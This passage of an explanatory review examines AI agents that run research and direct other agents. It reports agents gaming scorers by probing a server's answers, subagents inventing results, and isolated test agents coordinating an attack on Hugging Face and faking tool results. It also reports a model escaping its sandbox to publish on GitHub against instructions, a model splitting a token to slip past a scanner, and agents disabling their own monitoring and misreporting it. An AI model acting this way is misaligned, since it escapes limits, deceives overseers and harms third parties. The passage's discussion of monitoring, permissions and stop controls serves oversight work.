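The nine agents also raised their scores in ways that were unrelated to the research problem and that none of the researchers had predicted. The most frequent answer to a maths question was often correct, so an agent could label answers without using the weak model. On coding questions, agents wrote tests and ran the code to see whether it worked.

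They also extracted correct labels from the scoring server. For the five test examples they were least sure about, the agents changed only one answer at a time and resubmitted. If the score rose, the new answer was right. In another case, an agent trained the same method with many random seeds, kept the luckiest model, used it to train the next one and repeated this.

Wen and colleagues tried to block these tricks, but the agents found others. Limiting submissions worked only when agents were allowed around ten over hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, agents used their submissions more carefully and kept using the same tricks.

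The researchers ran the main experiment on a dataset of chat preferences because it was the hardest to game, but the agents could submit as often as they liked, so the 0.97 comes from a test they had practised on. Testing their methods on new data is a better check. The best method also worked on maths and coding, while another worked on maths but failed on coding. When the team tried one of the stronger methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the score rose by 0.5 points, which could be noise. Wen and colleagues suspect they didn't get good enough predictions out of the base model, so the method may still have some value at that scale.

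### Thirty days at eight cents a day

*Deep Researcher Agent* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system with a planner that ran for more than 30 days and cost almost nothing. Zhang, at the University of Tokyo, built and tested it on four projects, where it completed more than 500 cycles of planning, experimenting and analysis. The planner directs three workers, one at a time. One looks for ideas, one writes and runs code, and one writes reports. Zhang names only Claude Sonnet as the model, so the planner and workers seem to use the same one.

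The reported cost is 8 cents per 24-hour cycle. Most of the saving comes from not calling the model during training, which takes up nearly all of the time. Ordinary software checks every 15 minutes whether training is still running, and the model resumes only when training ends. The harness also clears the leader's conversation after every cycle and keeps at most 5,000 characters of notes, which avoids most of the re-reading that makes long runs expensive.

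Eight cents is too low, though, because it counts only planning (5 cents) and analysis (3 cents). Zhang's own breakdown also includes 8 cents for writing and launching the experiment, which brings the total to 16 cents. The memory records also show 120 cycles by day 30, or four a day, so if each cycle cost 16 cents, the system cost 64 cents a day. None of these figures includes the GPUs. At a dollar an hour, eight hours of training on one GPU would cost $8, so the model's share of the bill is small either way.

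The headline result, a 52% improvement, comes from the best of the four projects after more than 200 experiments. Zhang doesn't name the measure or report the gains in the other three. A 52% improvement could mean cutting an error rate from 50% to 24% or from 2% to 0.96%, which are very different achievements. Most of the gain came in the first 50 experiments. There was no comparison with a person or with the standard software that searches training settings automatically, so we can't tell how much the agent's judgement contributed.

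The 30-day run wasn't unattended, because a person gave the system new directions every three to five days, mainly for major changes such as switching to a different family of models. The system made the small decisions itself, but a person made many of the decisions to abandon one approach for another.

Some of the precautions are still worth copying. A short trial before each run caught faults in 18% of experiments, and fewer than 3% crashed afterwards. The leader also rereads the project's goals in every cycle, from a file that the agents can't change. But the harness deletes the oldest results when the notes fill up, so after a few weeks the agent could repeat an experiment because it has no record of the first attempt.

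### Two research papers in six days

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions whose answers could not be scored automatically. They took one question from each of two unpublished papers and asked an agent to write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference. One question was whether changes to a language model's weights could measure and control its personality traits. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data. The unpublished papers' authors then reviewed the results.

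The agent for each question ran on Claude Opus 4.8. It had six days, GPUs, full internet access and $3,000 to spend on model use, and it could delegate to subagents. Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences funded the study, and OpenAI provided credits for an extra run with its own model.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing GPU servers and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in an endless loop of errors. People intervened three times: to work around a bug in the harness, to extend the deadline from five days to six, and to ask for a more readable draft.

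Delegation went fairly well too. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which subagents invented or misreported results. The main agent, which had been told to check their work, caught all five.

The authors rejected both papers, giving the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the alarm paper 1. They objected mainly to the choice of data and experiments, and to conclusions the evidence didn't support. Kirgis and colleagues trace the result to five failures: poor judgement of what a publishable paper needs, uncreative responses to problems, not backing out of dead ends, poor use of time and money, and instruction drift.

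Both agents showed poor judgement early. They began with ideas that the human authors found reasonable and similar to their own, but tested them on small sets of artificial or hand-picked data. When the results were weak, they blamed the ideas rather than the tests. The alarm agent tried six ways of using the model's internal signals, and when all of them failed, it concluded that no such signal would work. The reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

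The agents also had instructions to get criticism from AI reviewers, which noticed many of the same weaknesses as the human reviewers. But the agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims, when they needed to run better experiments or reframe the question. Their own reviewing subagent did not recommend acceptance in any round of revision. One outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight.

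### Why the agents did not turn back

The agents backtracked, meaning they abandoned an approach and returned to an earlier choice, on single experiments but never on a whole project. The alarm agent rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours, then spent the remaining time, more than 100 hours, on a paper arguing that the alarm couldn't be built that way. The personality agent planned about 42 hours of exploration to compare three methods. Its first method gave some promising results, and it ended the exploration after five hours without trying the other two.

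Either agent could have given the question to a new subagent, whose empty context window would have held no record of the failed attempts. Both agents routinely used subagents for other work but rarely for this. The assignment may have contributed to the problem, since it required a paper and offered no way to report that the project had failed.

The best agents in Prime Intellect's contest did return to old ideas. Retesting an idea there took a few training runs and produced a number they could compare with the current record. In the paper-writing runs, going back meant setting aside a nearly finished draft without evidence that the alternative would be better. This probably partly explains why the two groups behaved differently, though the contest's best agents also ran on newer or stronger models.

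The agents misjudged their budgets as well. Both left more than half of their model budgets unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, Sol spent too quickly. It used the whole $3,000 in just over two days and had only a few hundred dollars left when it started to write.

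### Instruction drift

Instruction drift is an agent's tendency to follow its instructions less closely as a run goes on. The agents acknowledged the rules about how long to explore and later ignored them. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit. Each agent had one paid credit for the strongest AI reviewing tool, but only one agent used it.

Kirgis and colleagues blame compaction. A page limit from the first hour can easily disappear from a summary written on the fourth day. A bug in their harness made this worse by forcing it to restart the conversation 14 times in the alarm project and five times in the personality project. They don't think the restarts changed the result, since the two papers failed in similar ways. But both runs had restarts, so comparing them can't show how closely an agent would have followed its instructions without any.

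Forgetting instructions can't explain all of the failures. In the Codex run, Sol reread an instruction file at every turn but still produced badly formatted figures, ran experiments that were too small and made no original contribution. Rereading should help most with simple rules, such as a page limit, and least with an instruction to explore widely, which takes judgement to follow.

A harness can enforce the simple rules itself. Kirgis and colleagues tried this by blocking the agent from writing the paper during the first 48 hours, but a subagent could waive the rule if it judged that the agent had explored enough. A program that rejected any ten-page paper would not allow such exceptions.

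The study covers only two questions. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. Several of the researchers who led the study acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement by AI is near. Blind reviewers might have been a little kinder, but both papers broke the page limit, and the objections to the data were specific enough for other researchers to check.

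### The same failures across many tasks

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) tested agents on five published research projects, each with its main method removed. The agent got the data, the scoring program and the older methods, and had to invent a better one. In the main test, a single GPT-5 agent made three attempts at each project, with 12 hours and $10 per attempt.

Only one of the 15 runs beat the best older method. That run also beat the published solution on one measure, by 0.589 to 0.463. On the project's other measure, GPT-5's best result was 0.525, below the older method's 0.573, so whether the run counts as a success depends on which measure matters more. On average, the agent completed about a quarter of the subtasks.

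Progress usually stopped after about nine hours, and the agent spent most of another 12 hours and $10 on retries. Even when told the main idea of the missing method, the agent didn't beat the older methods, so Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude that it had more trouble carrying out ideas than finding them. Opus 4.8 had the opposite problem in the paper-writing runs. GPT-5 is about a year older than the strongest models of 2026, and newer models have probably improved more at engineering than at choosing what to engineer.

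Parallel work made the results worse. The agent averaged 0.13 when it could start several training jobs at once, compared with 0.39 for the ordinary agent, on a scale where 1 matches the published solution. In one run, the agent started three jobs, saw empty logs, assumed the jobs had failed and cancelled them all after 52 minutes. In another, it checked a job more than 55 times without noticing that it had stalled. A planner would make the same mistakes if it couldn't tell whether a worker was slow or stuck.

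In more than 20 runs on one project, the agents also kept producing the same basic method under different names. Nine agents at Anthropic had similarly converged on similar approaches until people gave them separate research directions. Adding workers that run on the same model may therefore produce a less than proportional increase in new ideas.

Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam*, published in September 2026, gives newer models 24 hours on each of 29 tasks. Each model works alone in the same harness. It can submit as often as it likes and sees a score each time, but a second, hidden test decides the result. The final measure rewards improvements that come early:

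AUARC = Σᵢ rᵢ·Δtᵢ / T

Here rᵢ is the hidden-test score of the agent's best submission during period i, Δtᵢ is the length of that period, and T is the length of the whole run. The "best" submission is the one with the highest visible score. If an agent improves the visible score with a trick that doesn't work on new data, its hidden score can fall. This happened to Claude Fable 5.1 on a task to speed up text generation.

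These agents kept improving for the full 24 hours, unlike GPT-5 in ResearchGym. GPT-6 Astra led for about the first three hours, and then Fable 5.1 overtook it. Bespoke Labs had a model classify 200 rounds of work by each agent. GPT-5.6 Sol spent 55.5% of its rounds only adjusting the settings of an existing method, compared with 27.5% for Astra and 7% for Fable 5.1. Some of that difference comes from Sol submitting more often, while Fable sometimes tested several variants privately before submitting. Agents that submitted more did not score higher.

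### When a score is enough

Agents made the most progress where they could get a trustworthy score within a few hours. In Prime Intellect's contest, the score showed agents which changes to keep and made it easy to return to an old idea. Anthropic's agents also had a quick score, but they could fake parts of it, so the researchers needed new datasets to find out what had really improved. The two agents that wrote papers had only reviews to guide them. Because the reviews nearly always ended in rejection, they gave little indication of whether a change of direction had helped.

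A good way to score results isn't enough by itself, since ResearchGym had one and GPT-5 still failed in 14 of 15 runs. The contest rewarded every small improvement to working code, while ResearchGym required a new method that beat a strong existing one. The studies also used different models, budgets and harnesses. A cleaner test would give the same agents the same research question twice, once with a score and once without.

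A mixed team would probably struggle most with deciding what to test, how strong the evidence had to be and when to start again, all of which Opus 4.8 got wrong. The planner makes these decisions, so cheaper workers can't fix them. In the two long team runs with large reported gains, Anthropic's and Zhang's, people had supplied or changed the main research directions.

An experiment by Bespoke Labs suggests that an expensive model could perhaps spend a day finding out what works and then brief cheaper models to apply it. The company condensed what agents had learned in long runs on a task into a one-sentence hint, then gave the hint to a fresh agent limited to 200 turns. Across 22 tasks, the hint raised Opus 5's average score from 0.441 to 0.547, closing about 70% of the gap to its full-run score of 0.592. The weaker Muse Spark 1.3 rose from 0.403 to 0.447, almost matching its full-run score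 of 0.449. However, each hint came from runs on the same task, and nobody has tested whether it would help on a new one.

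## What safety risks appear when an AI system gives orders to other AI systems?

Bad decisions by agents in the research runs mostly wasted time and money. An agent that can send email, delete files or reach other people's computers can do more damage, and delegation adds new ways for that to happen. A worker may help with something harmful because its brief describes only part of the job, or because it treats the planner's instruction as permission. It may have access it doesn't need, or return a report containing false or manipulated text. Afterwards, it can be hard to tell which agent was responsible.

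Much of the evidence comes from an accident in July 2026, when agents that were supposed to work alone began giving each other orders.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills, on tens of thousands of agents at once. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 of these supposedly isolated agents found a way to leave messages for each other. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts a public library of AI models. The agents gained access to some of the company's private data and code.

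Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI did not pay for their investigation, but it supplied about $400,000 of free model use and could remove confidential details from the report. The investigation mainly covered July 7 to 13, a period that excludes the agents' earlier behaviour in training and their later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

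The agents started looking for ways to cheat when they had tasks they couldn't solve. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks on the agents' message board came from those 198.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring program worked, rather than to steal answers. The agents had already worked out which answers to submit but thought the scorer would also check how they had found them. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents could have submitted those answers for full marks. The two motives overlapped. An AI classification of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. OpenAI puts more weight on the search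 for solutions.

### Did any agent direct the others?

Some agents took charge of others without a person giving them that role. The main early coordinator had a large budget and inherited the notes of an agent with the same task. It sent hundreds of assignments, which made up about 10% of all assignments on the message board while it was active. The recipients often passed parts of the work on. Wijk and colleagues chose 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that started with this coordinator.

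Some agents led the attack on Hugging Face, dividing it into "lanes" and assigning other agents to them. These orders explain only part of the attack. Of the 100 agents from the busiest hour, 25 joined partly because of an assignment or a division of labour. The 11 main coordinators had all stopped running by early on July 12, and activity fell sharply. Many other agents stopped at the same moment, so it is unclear whether the group depended on the coordinators.

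The group lacked most features of a planner-worker system. Each agent had its own task from OpenAI, could ignore an assignment, and didn't need a coordinator to approve its work. About 95% of the agents ran on one internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the case can't show whether cheaper workers obey more readily or judge requests less well.

OpenAI had also left out safeguards that its products use. In its own tests after the incident, models running with the harness and system prompt from its products were more than 100 times less likely to break into systems outside their task. A commercial planner and its workers would probably behave better than these agents.

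Ordinary delegation may still have contributed to the incident. OpenAI trains its frontier models to start subagents and exchange information with them through an official tool, according to its technical report. The company believes some models generalised from this training and learned to collaborate through improvised channels when the tool was switched off. It bases this on a review of past training runs, which can't show what a model trained without the tool would have done. If this explanation is right, training models to be better planners could also make them more likely to organise each other when nobody wants them to.

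### Workers that see only part of the job

A brief leaves out most of what the planner knows, so it may not reveal the purpose of the work. Suppose a manager asks a planner which employees are probably pregnant, so that he can pass them over for promotion. The planner asks one worker to list staff with regular medical appointments in the shared calendar, another to list recent changes to health insurance, and a third to list staff who have stopped travelling. Each brief could be ordinary office work, and no worker can tell how the manager will use the combined answer.

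A single agent would have the manager's request in its context window throughout, but in the team only the planner has it. If the planner fails to refuse, the workers can't make up for that, even if their developers carefully trained them to recognise discrimination.

The worker can also have information that the planner lacks. For example, a worker tidying a list of customers' email addresses might find a note that some of them have asked the company not to contact them. If it was told to return only valid addresses, it may leave the note out of its report, and the planner may then email everyone on the list, including those customers.

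A worker that notices a problem may be able to report it only to the planner, even if the planner caused it. The agents in the July incident had no obvious way to reach a person, and hardly any looked for one. Wijk and colleagues found three to six agents that considered alerting people, but none that tried. One agent that saw a private key in some logs posted a call for urgent containment on the message board, where the agent that had exposed the key could probably read it too.

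### When an instruction passes for permission

A worker usually can't check whether a person approved the planner's instructions. These instructions arrive where a user's request normally would, so the worker may treat them as having the user's authority.

OpenAI describes how this happened between two agents on the message board. One hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its task didn't authorise it to. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued, although the second agent had no more right to approve the action than the first.

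Some agents put the group's orders ahead of the tasks OpenAI had given them. Coordinators had other agents recruit volunteers for experiments that could make the volunteers fail their own tasks. One volunteer reasoned that it "should obey collective", then tried to delay, and seems to have gone ahead after another agent pressed it to keep its promise. A worker could face a similar conflict if its planner's instructions contradicted the user's.

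Agents also used their influence to stop each other. One proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the other agents for consent. Another objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first agent dropped the idea. Other agents refused to take part in the attack, but this was rare. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined it. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often recognised that they were acting outside their task.

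Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety* that whether a worker model carries out a harmful request depends on how the planner passes it on and on which two models are paired. The size of the effect depends on who judges the answers. The study tested mainly small, older models without tools, so its figures may not apply to current products. Still, the result means that testing a worker model by itself can't establish how safe it will be under a particular planner.

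### Workers with more access than they need

Most workers need much less access than the planner has, but the easiest way to start a worker is to give it everything the planner can use. Every extra permission increases the damage a worker can do by mistake, as when some of Delegent's small workers edited source files.

Gabe Goodhart of IBM points out that running an agent in a sandbox doesn't solve this problem, because an agent with permission to delete someone's email can still delete the wrong messages.

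The risk grows with the number of workers. Suppose each worker with permission to delete files has a 0.1% chance of deleting something important, independently of the others. If 100 workers have that permission, the chance that at least one deletes something important is about 9.5%. If only the ten workers that need the permission have it, the chance is about 1%.

Agents can also use their access in ways nobody intended. Before the incident, OpenAI had given many agents the same credentials for an internal service that supplied the software packages they needed to install. In May, agents in training used those credentials to build their first message board, where they could leave text for each other. They didn't need a message board, and they built it without exploiting any security flaw.

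### Reports that mislead the planner

In an attack called prompt injection, a web page contains hidden text that tells an AI system what to do. Goodhart says that nothing stops websites from including such text, and in the IBM article he doubts that current agent systems deal with the problem. Delegation adds a further risk because a worker that doesn't obey the text may still repeat part of it in its report, where the planner could mistake it for one of the worker's findings.

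For example, a company in the broadband comparison could hide a sentence on its website saying that the customer has already agreed to switch. A worker that reads the page might report this as fact. If the planner can place orders, it might then sign the household up without seeing that the claim came from the company selling the contract.

Reports can also mislead a planner when nobody is attacking it, as Wijk and colleagues found in their own investigation. They had about 1,300 transcripts to analyse, many of them millions of tokens long, so they gave most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which often managed large trees of subagents. This setup was much closer to a planner with workers than anything on the message board, although every agent ran on the same model.

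One analysis agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which often failed to highlight the most important findings. Wijk and colleagues had to trust much of it without being able to check it.

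Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. One of those agents had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with an innocent-looking description. The analysis agent's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent reviewed the case and repeated the attackers' mistaken idea of permission, suggesting that the first might have overstated the problem because the attacker had approval from the other agents on the board. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that Sol was lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed.

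### When no single agent made the decision

Responsibility becomes harder to assign when a harmful action results from several small decisions. Suppose a planner tells a worker to remove unused accounts from a photo service. The worker decides that an account is unused if nobody has logged in for a year, and a reviewer confirms that the deletion program runs correctly. A customer then loses ten years of photos. The planner did not choose the one-year limit, the worker followed its brief, and nobody asked the reviewer to check the limit.

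The records may not show who authorized an action either. Agents on the message board used names that any other agent could copy, and one accidentally posted under another's name, which set off an unintended action. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically, but at least one seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Another agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody replied, so it's hard to say who approved it.

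Some agents also tampered with the records. Wijk and colleagues found faked tool results in at least 96 of the transcripts. These were small, obvious experiments, meant to help fool the automatic scorer rather than people, but the researchers couldn't rule out subtler fakes.

### What system cards test

AI companies publish system cards that describe a new model's abilities and safety test results. Anthropic's cards include tests of models that direct subagents, but these tests measure how well the team answers questions.

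The blog post *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025) describes a test from the card of the same name, in which Opus 4.5 directed subagents that searched for information and ran on Haiku, Sonnet or Opus. Opus 4.5 scored about 12 points higher with the cheap Haiku subagents than alone. It also did much better than Sonnet as the planner when both had the same subagents.

A planner that reads only a worker's answer may not detect that the answer came from leaked material. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 system card* reports BrowseComp scores of 86.57% for a team of agents and 83.73% for a single agent. Anthropic had to correct both scores after an improved check found answers that the agents had reached in unintended ways. The check found 11 such answers in the team's results. When Anthropic removed the leaked material and reran those questions, the team still got eight right. The check also found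 three cases in the single agent's results that an earlier check had missed. The two counts can't be used to compare how often teams and single agents cheat, because the three exclude anything the earlier check had already caught.

Neither test measures whether a planner would divide up a harmful job, notice a worker exceeding its access, or reject a manipulated report. A model that directs workers well could be more dangerous when used by someone with bad intentions, because its workers would accomplish more.

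### Can dividing the work make it safer?

Dividing the work can also limit what each agent is able to do. A single agent that compares broadband contracts and orders the cheaper one has to read strangers' web pages while it has the power to buy. In a team, the worker that reads the pages doesn't need that power, so it can't place an order even if it obeys instructions hidden in one. If the harness accepts only a price and a page number from the worker, a false claim that the customer has consented can't reach the planner.

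Mistakes may also be easier to find. Niranjan Balasubramanian, a computer scientist at Stony Brook University, told IBM that dividing roles among agents "allows for effective debugging and analysis of failure modes". If the total for one contract is wrong, the fault is probably in the brief for that contract or in the record of the worker that read the contract, both of which are much shorter than the record of a single agent that read 120 pages. IBM sells AI systems, but the argument is familiar in software engineering, where programmers build large programs from small parts that they can test separately. In the paper-writing runs, the main agents caught all the misreporting by subagents that Kirgis and colleagues found, which offers some support.

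These benefits depend on the harness keeping the agents apart. OpenAI intended its agents not to communicate at all, a stricter separation than in any planner's team, but they shared a service that let them get around this. There were over a thousand agents, so even a well-funded investigation couldn't fully reconstruct what they did. A planner with three workers and separate credentials would be far easier to inspect.

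Teams on long jobs often need shared files, as AiScientist did, but an unauthorised instruction can spread through those files from one worker to the others without going through the planner.

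## What oversight is needed when planning is left to an AI model?

Somebody has to notice when a team of agents does something unapproved, but no person can read everything a large team does. At the peak of the FastRender project, Cursor's agents made about 1,000 commits an hour. At five minutes per commit, a person would need about 83 hours to read one hour's work.

People struggle to keep up with much less AI output than a long unattended run can produce. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its output with AI. The developers mostly used Cursor and Claude Code. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

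By April 2026, the number of pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) had grown 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers had grown 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. By a rough calculation from these shares and the growth in volume, people commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. AI reviewers filled much of the gap.

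The share of changes that the company had to undo did not rise afterwards. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but undiscovered security holes would not show up in that figure. They advise companies to decide in advance which changes can go through without human involvement. Anyone planning an unattended run has to make the same decision about every kind of action the agents can take.

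### Before the run: goals, access and limits

A written goal with acceptance tests makes it harder for a planner to declare bad work finished. The planner must not be able to edit the tests. In Prime Intellect's August contest, a locked scoring program probably helped prevent cheating. The main drawback is the time a person needs to write good tests.

Whoever writes the goal also has to specify which instruction takes priority when two conflict. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. It was attempting the same model-training contest Prime Intellect used. OpenAI told it to post results only on Slack, the company's chat system, but the contest's instructions said to submit them on the public site GitHub. Earlier models had given up, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox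 and then published its results on GitHub.

OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method. Six later records cite it, including one that Claude Opus 4.7 produced during Prime Intellect's trial.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to list the permitted targets and actions in every prompt. Testers should write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". In incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, Claude models had been told they had no access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic thinks this may have led them to doubt that the systems they reached were real. It also asks testers to confirm that a task is solvable, because agents often look for other routes when it isn't. For open-ended work, where nobody can confirm this, the goal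 should let the planner report failure. These rules come from incidents, and Anthropic gives no measurements of how well they work.

Giving each worker only the access it needs limits the damage when it ignores or misreads the goal. Anthropic now blocks outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default and has reduced the number of accounts with standing access to sensitive systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes similar changes, including the removal of potentially vulnerable shared services, and says they brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". A team with three workers can limit access much more cheaply by giving each one its own credentials. The July attack on Hugging Face shows what shared access can allow, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI estimates how many incidents its changes prevent.

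Access rules also need testing. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out and to contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. The second test is useful for any team of worker models.

Limits on money, time and depth of delegation keep a run from growing out of control. Suppose every agent can start five others, down to three levels below the planner. The team could reach 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 workers. With a $20 limit each, they could spend $3,100 without any worker exceeding its limit, so the whole team needs one shared budget. If workers couldn't start other workers, the maximum would be five workers and $100.

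An agent with a budget can still spend it badly. In the paper-writing study, GPT-5.6 Sol spent its money too early, and a separate allowance for each stage would probably have helped. A spending limit would not have stopped OpenAI's model from escaping its sandbox, because the escape took only an hour. A limit on refused actions might have stopped it by pausing the model after several failed attempts. Any tight limit will sometimes end a run that was about to succeed.

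### During the run: records and monitoring

To find out afterwards who decided what, an investigator needs a record that links every action to the brief that led to it, and every brief to the request above it. In the photo service example, such a record would show that the one-year limit came from a worker.

The harness should write this record where agents can't edit it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's safety-case guidelines, published on September 29, recommend write-once storage for transcripts. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, but the faked tool results in the July transcripts are a good reason to use write-once storage elsewhere too. Storing text is cheap, though reading it can be expensive, as it was in the outside investigation of the July incident.

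A complete record can also reveal a pattern that no single action shows. In another run at OpenAI, a model tried to take other systems' private solutions from a scoring server. A scanner blocked the attempt after detecting an authentication token, a string that works like a password. The model then split the token in two, disguised the pieces and had its program join them as it ran, so the whole token never reached the scanner.

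OpenAI suspended access to the model and built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user has looked at it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, though the company gives no counts. OpenAI itself judged everything they missed to be of low severity, but one miss was a command to kill every process the model was allowed to kill on its machine, which did no harm only because it timed out.

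NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a four-layer system that OpenAI had by October. Lightweight detectors first look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. A reviewing model then reads the agent's recent conversation, and an investigating agent looks into anything the reviewer flags. In sensitive work, a further automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs before alerting a person. When OpenAI uses Codex internally or trains frontier models, the reviewer checks at the end of every turn and whenever an agent compacts its conversation.

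OpenAI acknowledges that it had no such monitors running on the tests where the July incident began. When OpenAI replayed the incident, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the first escape and more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Nobody outside the company has published a check of that result.

Better evidence comes from a real escape in September, when a model in training reached the internet through a flaw in the settings for DNS, the internet's address system. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, which was fast but too late to stop the model from getting out.

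OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. The increase could be much larger for a mixed team, because a strong monitor may cost more than the workers it monitors. In the earlier 100-step example, two Qwen workers produced 140,000 tokens of new text, and the job cost $0.34. Having GPT-6.1-Sol read that text once would add $0.28, or about 82%. The job would still cost less than having Sol do it alone.

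Agents can also interfere with their monitors. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports two cases from October. An agent doing a repair switched off automatic alerts to the security team because of an earlier instruction not to send messages while it searched Slack. Another disconnected a program from its monitor to match a reference version, then told the user it hadn't. Neither agent should have been able to change the monitoring.

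Human reviewers can also dismiss correct alerts. Anthropic found that its monitors had correctly flagged some flawed training environments, but its reviewers had dismissed them as false alarms.

Customers can't assume that a provider watches their agents this closely. OpenAI writes in the GPT-6 Astra system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, that the main protection in large external deployments is the model's own alignment (its tendency to behave as intended). OpenAI sees monitoring in those deployments mainly as a way to learn about misbehaviour.

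### Approvals and stopping

The harness should require a person's approval before any step that can't be undone. The Google DeepMind proposal *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) calls for stricter limits on steps such as making a trade, deleting a database or sending an email outside the company.

Telling a model to ask before it acts isn't enough oversight. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it went ahead with tasks without asking the user for permission, according to a Wall Street Journal article that thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

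Waiting for approvals slows work, especially at night, and people approve things without much thought when there are too many. At the company studied by He and colleagues, the median reviewer's approvals without a comment roughly doubled, while reviews with comments stayed at about three a month. That was code review, but people who approve hundreds of agent actions will probably behave similarly. A team can avoid most requests by making actions reversible. Workers can move files to a holding folder instead of deleting them, and save emails as drafts instead of sending them. A person can then approve the whole batch in the morning.

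A stop order has to reach every worker, including any that other workers started. OpenAI says its "Control Room" can halt all further model output from a research job within 35 seconds. OpenAI built it into the system that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each job having its own shutdown procedure. Agents need model output to choose each action, so the order also reaches workers the planner no longer tracks.

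Programs that the agents have started can keep running after the agents are stopped, so a full stop must also end those programs and cancel the workers' credentials. Customers can't control a provider's servers, but they can send every model call through one harness with a single off switch. Stopping a run loses some work, though much less if the team regularly saves its state to files.

Someone also has to be willing to stop a run. When OpenAI's monitors report a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, or they are expected to pause the work. This rule causes more unnecessary pauses, but it keeps a run from continuing just because nobody is sure whether the breach is real.

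### After the run: tests and audits

Tests that no agent has seen can show whether an apparent improvement is real. They need fresh data and someone who didn't build the system, so they are expensive. The evidence for them is strong, since in both Anthropic's and Bespoke Labs' experiments some gains disappeared on new data.

Tests don't show how the team got its result, so someone also has to audit its actions. OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity that its first detectors pass to the next layer of review. Random samples are good at finding common problems but poor at finding rare ones. If a run contains k harmful actions and the reviewer recognises every one it sees, a 5% sample includes at least one with probability

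P = 1 − 0.95ᵏ

An auditor who reads a random 5% of actions has a 5% chance of seeing a harmful action if there is only one, a 51% chance of seeing at least one if there are 14, and a 90% chance if there are 45. Auditors should therefore read every irreversible action and sample only the rest.

Adding more AI auditors may help less than expected. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared AI and human reviews of papers from Nature-family journals, with 45 scientists judging the reviews. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two people and 5.1% for a person and an AI. Most of the criticisms that only the AI reviewers raised were correct, so the AI reviewers were still useful. But if a team already has two AI auditors, a person will probably find more new problems than a third AI would. The study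 covered reviews of papers, so the exact figures may differ for audits of agent transcripts.

OpenAI has also let outsiders test its safeguards. РБК-Украина's *ИИ может взломать систему изнутри* reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing them and found several weaknesses.

### Who gave the order?

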